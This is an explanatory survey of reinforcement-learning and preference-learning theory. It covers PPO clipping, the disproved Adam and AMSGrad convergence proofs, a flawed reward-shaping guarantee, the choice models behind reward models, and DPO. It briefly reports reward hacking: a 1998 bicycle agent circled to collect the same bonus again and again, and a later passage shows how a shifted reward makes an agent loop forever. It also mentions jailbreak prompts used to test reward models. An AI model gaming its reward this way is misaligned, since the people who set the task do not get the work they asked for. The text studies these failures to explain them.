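PPO scored better than TRPO, and researchers widely credited clipping. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the standard PPO code with its paper and found nine further changes that the paper described barely or not at all, and that the corresponding TRPO code lacked:

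- clipping changes in the value estimates
- scaling the rewards
- a special initialisation of the network weights
- lowering the learning rate during training
- clipping the rewards
- normalising the observations
- clipping the observations
- using tanh activations in the networks
- capping the overall size of the gradient

They had enough computing power to test every combination of the first four, 16 versions of PPO in all. For each version they tried several learning rates on Humanoid and Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and kept the one that did best across five random seeds. Reward scaling, the initialisation and the falling learning rate each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores.

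They then ran PPO and TRPO with and without the code-level changes to separate the effect of those changes from the effect of the algorithm. They also ran PPO with the changes but without the clipping in its policy objective. Each score is an average over at least 80 trained agents.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard code | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
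| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without clipping, with the changes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO beats TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the code-level changes, PPO trails TRPO by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. The core algorithm therefore accounts for none of the original lead on Walker2d, about a fifth on Hopper and two fifths on Humanoid.

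Engstrom and colleagues go further and write that, with the changes held fixed, the choice of algorithm does not seem to have a significant effect. Their Humanoid scores don't fit that claim, since TRPO with the changes beats standard PPO by 224 points, well outside the margins of error. The comparison somewhat favours TRPO, because they searched for the best combination of changes for TRPO but used the standard settings for PPO.

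### What remains of the credit for clipping

PPO without clipping beat PPO without the code-level changes on all three tasks. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping is unnecessary for high performance and that there is "little difference" between standard PPO and the version without clipping. The difference is small on Humanoid, but on Walker2d the unclipped version scored 425 points lower, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The unclipped version also had its own search over the code-level changes, which led to policy learning rates five to eight times lower than standard PPO's on Walker2d and Humanoid. The smaller steps may have partly substituted for clipping.

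Clipping also fails to keep the ratio ρ within the permitted range, as it was designed to do. At the start of each update the two policies are identical, so ρ equals 1 and the clip has no effect on the first step, however large that step is. Once ρ has left the range in the favoured direction, the sample's gradient is zero, so that sample does not pull the policy back. On Humanoid, Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded 1 + ε, with or without the code-level changes. The average KL divergence did stay small, but it rose throughout training without the changes, while with them it peaked halfway through and then fell.

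Later studies have not settled whether clipping matters. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) summarises several of them. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents and recommended clipped PPO over four other policy losses, though they did not test PPO with only a KL penalty. Hsu and colleagues found that a KL penalty matched or beat clipping outside the usual simulated-robot benchmarks, and Sun and colleagues argued that PPO doesn't need clipping. Clipping is still the default, and GRPO, the method behind many recent reasoning models, builds on it.

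Colletti and Holzinger argue that the difference between clipping and a KL penalty is partly illusory. They prove that a KL-style penalty gives exactly the same gradient as clipping if its strength can vary from sample to sample. The strength is zero where clipping leaves the gradient unchanged and −ρÂ where clipping removes it. On five simulated-robot tasks, the two versions produced indistinguishable training curves, as the proof implies.

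The identity is exact, but its implications for ordinary KL penalties are limited. The penalty strength, −ρÂ, was chosen to cancel the sample's gradient, and it is negative for actions that turned out well, whereas an ordinary penalty's strength is positive. The penalty form therefore pulls a policy back no more than clipping does, consistent with the large ratios that Engstrom and colleagues measured.

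## Published theorems that proved false, and how they were corrected or retracted

The mathematics behind action-dependent baselines was sound, though it did not explain the results. In two other well-known papers, the central guarantee is false. One introduced Adam, among the most popular algorithms for training neural networks. The other is about reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning agent extra rewards to speed up its learning. Both guarantees have counterexamples small enough to work through by hand.

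### What the Adam theorem promised

Basic gradient descent moves every parameter against its gradient by the same multiple, the learning rate. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an algorithm that adjusts the step for each parameter separately. It keeps two running averages, one of the recent gradients g_t and one of their squares:

m_t = β₁·m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)·g_t

v_t = β₂·v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)·g_t²

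It then moves the parameter x by −α_t · m_t / √v_t, where α_t is the learning rate. Dividing by √v_t gives relatively larger steps to parameters whose gradients are small. The recommended settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

Kingma and Ba assumed that the algorithm picks a value x_t at each step and then incurs a loss f_t(x_t). The losses can change from step to step but must be convex, meaning bowl-shaped or straight, so that any local minimum is also a global one. The regret R_T is the total loss after T steps minus the total for the best fixed value of x. Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's average regret, R_T/T, shrinks to zero at least as fast as 1/√T, provided that the step size α_t falls as 1/√t and the momentum parameter β₁ decays toward zero. They acknowledged that the analysis does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

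### A loss that sends Adam the wrong way

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first published in 2018) gave a counterexample to the claim that Adam converges. It has one parameter, x, between −1 and 1, and a loss that cycles through Cx, −x and −x, where C is above 2. The loss sums to (C − 2)x over each cycle, so the best fixed value of x is −1. The counterexample uses β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), and returns x to the interval whenever a step leaves it.

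With C = 3, β₂ is 0.1. After the first few cycles, the moves, in multiples of the learning rate, are:

| Step in the cycle | Gradient | √v_t | Gradient descent moves x by | Adam moves x by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.86 | −3 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.31 | +1 | +0.76 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.04 | +1 | +0.97 |
| Total | | | −1 | +0.68 |

Gradient descent moves toward −1, the best value, while Adam moves toward +1, the worst. Adam divides the one large gradient by a large number, but that gradient has little effect on the divisor two steps later, so the two small gradients outweigh it. Reddi and colleagues proved by induction that if Adam starts at 1, it is back at 1 at the beginning of every cycle. The total loss over each cycle is then at least 2C − 4 higher than it would be at −1. For C = 3, the average regret never falls below two thirds.

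Practitioners do not train with β₂ = 0.1, so Reddi and colleagues proved a more general result. For any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ below √β₂, which includes the recommended settings, Adam fails on some sequence of convex losses. The same holds when the losses are drawn at random. The small constant that Adam's code adds to the denominator does not prevent the failure. In a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the loss was 1010x once every 101 steps and −10x otherwise, and Adam again went to +1.

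The theorem's proof fixes Adam's settings first, then constructs a loss with a gradient large and rare enough that its influence on Adam's updates fades. The theorem therefore does not rule out settings that work for a particular problem, and Reddi and colleagues conclude that the settings have to depend on the problem.

### Where the proof fails

Kingma and Ba's proof bounds the regret by several sums. The important one, leaving out a constant, is

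Σ (x_t − x*)² · [ √v_t / α_t − √v_(t−1) / α_(t−1) ]

where x* is the best fixed value. They replaced each squared distance with D², the largest it could be. Neighbouring terms then cancel, and what remains grows only as fast as √T, which is what the theorem needs.

Replacing the distance with a larger one gives an upper bound on a term only if the term's bracket is not negative. The bracket is the increase in the inverse of Adam's step size, so the proof assumes the step size never increases. In the example, √v_t drops from 2.86 to 1.31 right after the large gradient. The bracket is then negative, so the larger distance makes the term smaller and the result is no longer an upper bound.

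Reddi and colleagues also reported problems in two supporting lemmas. One claims that the sum of |g_t|/√t is at most 2G times the length of the vector of gradients, where G is a bound on their size. This fails when the gradients are small enough, because halving every gradient and G halves the left side but quarters the right. For a single gradient of 0.1 with G = 0.1, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.02.

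Even if the theorem had been true, it would have guaranteed little in practice. Its bound contains the factor 1/(1 − λ)², where λ controls how fast β₁ decays. Kingma and Ba describe λ as typically close to 1 and give 1 − 10⁻⁸ as an example, which makes the factor 10¹⁶.

### AMSGrad and a second faulty proof

Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant called AMSGrad, which replaces v_t in the denominator with the largest v_t so far, so the denominator can never fall. In the C = 3 example it stays near 2.86, so the three moves become −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, and x moves toward −1, as it should. In what they called a preliminary study, AMSGrad also reached a lower training loss than Adam on two image-classification datasets.

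On 7 April 2019, Phuong and Phong (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, reported that the new proof was faulty too. It contains terms of the form

[ (x_t − x*)² − (x_(t+1) − x*)² ] / (1 − β₁,t)

multiplied by a positive number. Here β₁,t is the value of β₁ at step t, which the theorem lets vary up to a maximum of β₁. Reddi and colleagues replaced β₁,t with that maximum, which makes the fraction larger only if the bracket is positive, meaning that the step brought x closer to x*. Phuong and Phong tried AMSGrad on the problem with gradients of 1010 and −10 from the original paper. The first step took x from 1 to 0.9968, toward the best value of −1, and the second took it back to 0.9971. At the second step the bracket is negative.

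This mistake, like the one in the Adam proof, is to enlarge one factor of a product without checking the sign of the other. Phuong and Phong found this second mistake in Kingma and Ba's proof too, and in three later papers by other groups. Those groups probably adapted the standard argument without rechecking that line.

Reddi and colleagues posted a revised proof on 19 April, twelve days after Phuong and Phong's paper appeared. It regroups the terms so that the enlarged factor multiplies only differences that AMSGrad keeps nonnegative, and bounds the remainder with a larger constant. One term of the bound grows by a factor of 2/(1 − β₁), or 20 at β₁ = 0.9. Phuong and Phong offered two repairs, a new theorem for particular schedules of β₁ and a modified algorithm, AdamX, for the general case.

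Wang, Li and Yuan (2026), in *ProofLoom*, re-examined the 2018 version with a system of AI agents that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They found that the proof's bound fails when β₁,t goes from 0.9 to 0 and back to 0.9 over three steps, which the theorem's conditions allow. The bounded quantity then exceeds the supposed limit by about 6.4. Requiring that β₁,t never rise repairs the original argument.

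Adam's theorem is false, because a complete run violates it. The examples against AMSGrad's original theorem show only that its proof fails, so the bound might still hold. The revised theorem requires β₁ to decay, but practitioners usually keep it constant, as Reddi and colleagues acknowledge. With a constant β₁, one term of the bound grows as T^1.5, which is too fast to show that the average regret shrinks.

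### Turning advice into reward

An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so researchers often add smaller rewards along the way, but these can backfire. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent from 1998 that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal but instead rode in a loop, collecting the same bonus repeatedly.

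In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved that one form of bonus is safe:

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor, and the potential Φ any fixed function of the state. In the sum of discounted bonuses, every potential except the starting state's cancels, leaving only −Φ of that state. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If the potential also depends on the action, the shift is −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them.

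Most advice, such as "go right or down", does not come as a potential. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert it. Their method takes any function that rewards the advised actions and learns a potential from it while the agent learns the task. The potential estimates the discounted sum of future advice rewards, with the sign reversed. The bonus is

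F = γ·Φ_(t+1)(s′, a′) − Φ_t(s, a)

where Φ_t is the potential as learned by time t. They claimed that the agent's values are then off by only Φ_0, the initial potential. If Φ_0 is zero, the agent would need no correction, and even bad advice could not change the best policy.

Behboudian and colleagues redid the sum. An agent that takes action a at time t collects bonuses from t onward, so the term left after cancellation is −Φ_t(s, a), which uses the current potential. Φ_0 is correct only for the agent's first action.

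The effect appears even with a single decision. Suppose action A earns a reward of 1, action B earns 0, and either action ends the episode. The advice wrongly assigns B a reward of 2. The learned potential of B approaches −2, so the bonus for B approaches 0 − (−2) = 2. The agent learns to value A at 1 and B at 2, so it chooses B. Adding back the current potentials gives the true values, 1 for A and 0 for B.

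In general, once the potential has settled, the average bonus equals the advice reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues presented this as a strength, writing that their method "captures the input reward function in expectation". But giving an agent an arbitrary reward in full can change the best policy, so this property and the guarantee cannot both hold for all advice.

### Why the tests missed it, and the replacement

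The original experiments used only good advice. In one, an agent crossed a 20 × 20 grid to the bottom right corner while the advice rewarded moves right or down. In the other, an agent balanced a pole on a cart. Behboudian and colleagues reran both tasks and also found that the advice sped up learning. Such tests cannot expose the flaw, because an agent pulled toward good advice still behaves well.

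They then built a 2 × 2 grid in which the advice rewarded moves away from the goal. Across 50 runs, the agent did not settle on the best route, and more exploration at the start did not help. When they added the current potential back, the agent found the best route.

The corrected method no longer served its purpose. Given good advice on the same grid, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the potential keeps falling as the advice accumulates, while the bonuses the agent has already received reflect older, smaller adjustments. Suppose the agent earned a bonus of 1 for an advised action when that action's potential was −1, and the potential has since fallen to −1.5. The agent now subtracts 1.5 from a value that gained only 1, so it avoids the advised action for a while.

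Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its values Q from the true reward and learns Φ separately, and it chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξ·Φ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 in equal steps, one per episode. After that the agent is an ordinary learner, so the advice no longer affects the policy it finally learns. PIES found the best route in the small grid despite the bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than an unaided agent on the large grid and the pole task. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly ξ fell based on the quality of the advice. In the small grid, ξ reached 0 after five episodes for bad advice and fifty for good. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess how quickly to lower ξ.

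### How the corrections reached readers

Authors can correct a paper by posting a new version on a preprint server such as arXiv, or by publishing an erratum, a short notice that lists the mistakes. They can also withdraw a preprint. A journal can retract an article, which tells readers not to rely on it. Often, though, the correction appears only in a paper by other researchers.

A new arXiv version corrected the AMSGrad proof. A footnote in its appendix says that the original proof "had a missing constant factor", which describes the effect on the bound but not the invalid step that caused it. Neither the footnote nor the reference list mentions Phuong and Phong. The 2018 conference version still has the old proof. The review article *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) advises readers to take the general idea from Reddi and colleagues and the details from Phuong and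 Phong. Nota and Thomas likewise replaced their faulty proof about discounted policy gradients in a later version.

Adam's arXiv text still contains the false theorem and its proof, so readers have to learn of the refutation elsewhere. The acknowledgements do mention an earlier correction. Kingma and Ba thank a reader at Duke University for spotting an error in the original derivation of AdaMax, a variant of Adam, but do not describe the error.

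Five years later, Harutyunyan co-wrote a separate paper correcting the shaping result. At least some of the later literature reflects the correction. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to the 2015 method's "claimed policy-invariance guarantee" and describes PIES as an alternative.

A revision can also change the algorithm. Wang and colleagues describe PULM-DGD, a method for computers that minimise a shared loss by exchanging messages over a network. The first version of the paper, from 2025, gave an update with a wrong sign and a missing step-size factor. In a two-computer example that starts at the best value, 0, this update drifts toward 50.5, and the average squared gradient exceeds 618, although the theorem's upper bound is 0.09. The third version corrects the update, so anyone who had programmed the method from the first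 version would need to change their code.

Errata do not always fix the error. Wang and colleagues also checked algorithms from a 2020 textbook by Lan, who has published a list of corrections. One lemma in the book covers functions defined on a limited region, but its proof needs them to be smooth outside that region too. The list includes a revised version of the lemma, which still needs the same condition. The other corrections do not address any of the 15 mistakes that Wang and colleagues found in the book.

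Wang and colleagues listed 28 discrepancies in the textbook and research papers they checked, and matched only three to later corrections by the original authors: the one in AMSGrad and two in PULM-DGD. The discrepancies vary greatly in severity. One corollary in Lan's book is false as printed, because it bounds a gap at 57 in an example where the actual gap is about 68. In another case, an argument about choosing the best of several candidates is invalid, but the repaired proof gives a slightly stronger guarantee than the original. A theorem about an algorithm called SPIDER is stated for one version of the algorithm but proved for another, and changing the label fixes it.

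## Reward models fitted under the wrong account of human choice

The errors in the previous section were in proofs. A reward model can go wrong even when every step of its derivation is valid, because the derivation starts from an assumption about how people choose. Developers look for the scores that best explain the observed choices, and those scores depend on what they assume a choice expresses. If the assumption is wrong, each response still gets a score, but the score estimates something other than the reward. Researchers have studied this problem closely for two assumptions: that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the reward earned within it, and that everyone who compares responses wants the same things.

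### Partial return and regret

In robotics and games, people often compare two segments, short clips of an agent's behaviour. Researchers usually model these choices as depending on partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. Suppose that every step gives an agent a reward of −1 until it reaches a goal. One segment shows the agent taking two steps toward the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time, although most people would surely prefer the first.

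Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied an alternative based on regret, which is how much return a segment gives up compared with the best possible behaviour. They define it through the optimal advantage of an action:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V*(s) is the return from acting optimally from s onwards. The advantage here compares an action with the best action, rather than with the policy's average as in PPO, so it is zero for a best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is minus the sum of its advantages. In the example, each step away from the goal has an advantage of −2, because the agent loses 1 for the step and 1 more to undo it. The second segment therefore has a regret of 4 and the first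 has none, and the regret model predicts that 98% of choices favour the first.

### Why the fit recovers the advantage

Both models have the same form:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ( Σ g over segment 1 − Σ g over segment 2 )

The function g is the reward for each step under partial return and the advantage, A*, under regret. The fitting program is the same either way, since it only finds the g that makes the observed choices most probable. If people choose by regret, the program therefore estimates A*. Developers who believe people choose by partial return will then give that estimate to a reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were a reward.

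Mistaking an exact A* for the reward does not change which policies are best, whatever the discount factor, because the best action in every state earns 0 and any worse action earns less. Knox and colleagues note that A* equals the true reward plus the safe shaping bonus of Ng and colleagues, with V* as the potential. In their simulations, a standard algorithm learned faster from A* than from the true reward, both when A* was exact and when they estimated it from 100,000 simulated choices.

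An estimated advantage can cause trouble when used as a reward, because adding a constant c to g at every step doesn't change the predicted choices between segments of equal length. In the example, a step away from the goal and back again then earns −2 + 2c. If c is 1.5, each round trip earns 1, so the agent goes back and forth forever instead of reaching the goal. If c is negative, the problem arises in tasks that the agent should keep going, because every step then earns a negative reward and the agent prefers to end the task. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated advantage has neither problem, since the constant doesn't affect which action is highest.

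Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the estimate in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds and found the same performance in 1,005 of them. They had predicted that any difference would depend on whether the most rewarding loop, a path that returns to its starting state, had a positive or negative total reward. Of the 75 runs that differed, 73 fitted the prediction, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal. Extending the segments past the end of the task with steps that earn nothing partly solves the problem, because it brings the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to zero. The regret model generated the choices in these runs, so the results assume that people choose by regret and are not evidence that they do.

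### What this means for chatbots

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbot training, where the state is the conversation so far, an action is a whole reply, and labellers compare single replies. Developers call the fitted score a reward, but they train the model to maximise each reply's score on its own, ignoring later turns. This is equivalent to a discount factor of 0, a choice that Knox and colleagues call unexplained. If labellers choose by regret, the score is an advantage, which already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so picking the highest-scoring reply is correct.

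The code is the same under both readings. Knox and colleagues offer their reading as a more consistent account of a method that works, but did not test whether labellers think ahead in this way. They also warn against concluding that the partial return model is safe, because the arbitrary constant often biases agents toward or against ending a task.

The case for regret rests partly on a 2022 report by Knox and others that it fits a set of human choices better than partial return does. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes people know a great deal about how the task works, and proposes an intermediate model in which people need to understand only what follows from the policy they are evaluating. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach and tries to make people's choices fit a given model by showing them extra information,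 training them first or rewording the question.

### Pooling people who disagree

Partial return and regret both assume a single set of preferences, but developers usually pool comparisons from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice or which instructions they were following.

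Suppose 60% of people value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Everyone always picks the response they value more. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted Bradley–Terry model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the average value across people is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the error. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy picks A 98% of the time.

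More comparisons would not help, because the minority picks B whether they value it at 1, 10 or 1,000, and if they valued it at 1, A would have the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. Numerical ratings would show how much people value each option, but only if everyone used the scale in the same way. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less often to the students who need them.

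With more than two responses, the fit ranks them by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which means that for every response y

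average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher count always has a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Zermelo, well before RLHF.

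A response's Borda count depends on which other responses are in the data. If we add a response C that is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, 60% of people might rank the three A, B, C and 40% might rank them B, C, A. A then beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a count of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C always, for a count of 0.7. B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. This happens to improve the result here, but it doesn't reflect how much anyone values B. Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a particular problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first again.

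Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each response. In the example, the distributions differ because people disagree far more about B than about A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effect in Anthropic's public preference data, where labellers judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful reply above a safe one in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for one trained on both. They then fitted a distribution of scores to each response and judged responses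 by its low end, which penalises replies that score differently on the two standards. The best version reduced the rate to 13%, with 66% accuracy on helpfulness, against 68% for the ordinary combined model.

### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a measure called distortion to describe how badly a method can do. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example with A and B, a policy that always picks A falls short of the best by a factor of 4/0.6, or about 6.7.

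They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ( s·(u(x) − u(y)) ). The number s, which they write as β, measures how reliably people choose the option they prefer.

Some unreliability in people's choices is useful because it reveals how strongly they feel. With the utilities in the example divided by 10 and s set to 5, the majority, whose preference is mild, picks A only 62% of the time, while the minority picks B more than 99% of the time. A's overall share drops to 38%, and the fit correctly favours B. Once s exceeds about 16, the fit favours A again.

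Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many responses. This is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5.0 at s = 10. The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens out. At s = 10, a utility gap of 0.1 already raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 73%, and a gap ten times as large can raise it only to almost 100%. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a few people's strong preference for one response exactly balances everyone else's mild preference against it. Every comparison then splits evenly, so nothing in the data distinguishes the response with the highest average utility from the others.

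One method achieves this limit. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) does without scores and treats training as a game between two policies, in which each produces a response and people choose between them. The method looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. Because that policy also holds its own against the one with the highest average utility, its average utility cannot be too far below the best. For large s, the approximate distortions are:

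| | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee for any method | s/2 | s/2 |
| Nash learning | s/2 | s/2 |
| RLHF | between s and s²/4 | at least exponential in s |

In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF. The exponential result uses three responses, a, b and c. Nearly all comparisons involve c, but the reference policy almost never produces it, so the KL limit restricts the trained policy to a and b. Suppose s = 10 and three people in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0, while everyone else values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. Against c, b wins about 3.5 times in 10,000 and a wins about 2.7 times. RLHF therefore scores b higher and trains the policy to produce it, although the average utility of a is over 300 times as high.

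This example requires the compared responses to be very different from the reference policy's own. When the two match, Gölz and colleagues know that RLHF's distortion can reach about s, but not whether it can be worse. Developers who collect comparisons on responses from the reference policy may therefore avoid the exponential case.

Worst-case bounds also don't predict results in an ordinary population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. They assumed that people always pick the coffee they rated higher. The bound guarantees nothing in that case, but Nash learning's distortion for the worst-served group averaged only 1.28. Picking coffees at random did better on this measure, at 1.12, because Nash learning raised average utility overall but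 lowered it for several groups. A method that took people's groups into account achieved 1.08.

### When the ranking survives

A reward model with the wrong scores may still rank responses correctly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) defends the standard fit on this ground, arguing that later optimisation needs only a correct ranking. This is true if a developer samples several responses and keeps the best. It is not quite true of RLHF with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy then depends on the gaps between scores. Doubling every score, for example, has the same effect as halving the penalty. The paper's argument also assumes that each response has one true utility, which annotators misjudge more often when two responses are close. In the example with A and B, people disagree because they want different things, not because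 they misjudge the responses.

The defence has some support where a single true reward exists. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses datasets in which the chosen response is the best of N samples. If the rejected response is drawn independently, the standard fit preserves the true ranking even though the data never include the true rewards. Independence matters because, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent, a Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences in the data exactly. Developers can arrange this by generating good and bad responses separately. In other datasets, the fit may return only the closest Bradley–Terry model, with more frequent pairs counting for more. The fitted reward then depends on which responses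 the developers sampled, as it did when C joined A and B.

Other results show the ranking failing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, had GPT-4o-mini play 200 personas based on interviews with real people and estimate each one's preferences over 43,834 pairs of responses. The standard fit disagreed with the personas' average utility on 12–13% of pairs, partly because it gives more weight to people whose choices are uncertain than to those with strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues replaced the loss with one that depends only on which response wins, not on how confidently the model predicts it, and the disagreement fell to about 8%. They proved that this recovers the right ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The new fit would still rank A above B in the example, where the majority and the average disagree.

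A wrong choice model can also cause errors when there is only one true reward. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming the wrong kind of preference function can rank a better job applicant or research paper below a worse one. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested several algorithms on control tasks with simulated choices. Most of them performed significantly worse when the probability of a choice depended linearly on the difference in reward but the algorithms assumed a logistic curve. One possible reason is that rewards add up over many steps, so ranking single steps correctly is not enough. Earning 5 and then 0 is better than earning 2 twice, but the order reverses if the fitted scale shrinks the 5 to a 3 and leaves the 2s unchanged.

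## Direct preference optimization and the claim that it matches RLHF

RLHF trains a reward model and uses it to train a policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* says the method "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". The algebra behind this claim is correct, but whether the claim holds for a real language model depends on how people choose between responses, which responses they compare, and what the policy can represent.

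### From a reward to a policy

The derivation starts from the optimal RLHF policy, π* = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z. Solving this formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model:

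P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · [ log( π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) ) − log( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ] )

The reward no longer appears. DPO replaces π* with the policy π and adjusts π to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

Let y_w be the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. A policy's log ratio for the pair is log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ), and the margin m is the policy's log ratio minus the reference's. The loss for one comparison is

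−log σ( β·m )

and its gradient is

−β · σ(−β·m) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

Each update therefore raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The weight σ(−β·m) is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, and shrinks as the margin grows. The paper's appendix mistakenly swaps the two responses in the loss and derives a gradient that gives the most weight to pairs the policy already orders correctly. The main text and the published code have the correct version.

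### When the two methods agree

Suppose people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability p, and the data contain many labels for this pair. The average loss is

−p · log σ(β·m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−β·m)

The expected DPO loss has slope σ(β·m) − p with respect to β·m, so it is lowest when β·m equals log( p / (1 − p) ), the log-odds of the preference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this result for preferences of any kind. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward gap, so the margin m that minimizes the loss is the reward gap divided by β, which is also the margin of the optimal RLHF policy.

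Comparing one pair of responses determines only the ratio of their probabilities. If the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses, they determine every ratio. Since the probabilities sum to one, the ratios then determine the whole policy, and DPO has the same optimum as RLHF.

The agreement between DPO and RLHF does not depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption being true. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, then every reward function corresponds to a policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Training an unrestricted policy with DPO is therefore the same as fitting an unrestricted reward model and then solving the RLHF problem exactly. If people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, both methods end up with the same wrong fit.

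Such a mismatch can occur even when people's preferences have a consistent order. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 1, so the Bradley–Terry model requires log-odds of 2 for A over C, which is 88%. If the true figure is also 73%, no set of scores fits all three pairs, however large the network. Wills and colleagues measure the mismatch by summing the log-odds around the triangle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which here gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. They prove that the average square of this sum is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

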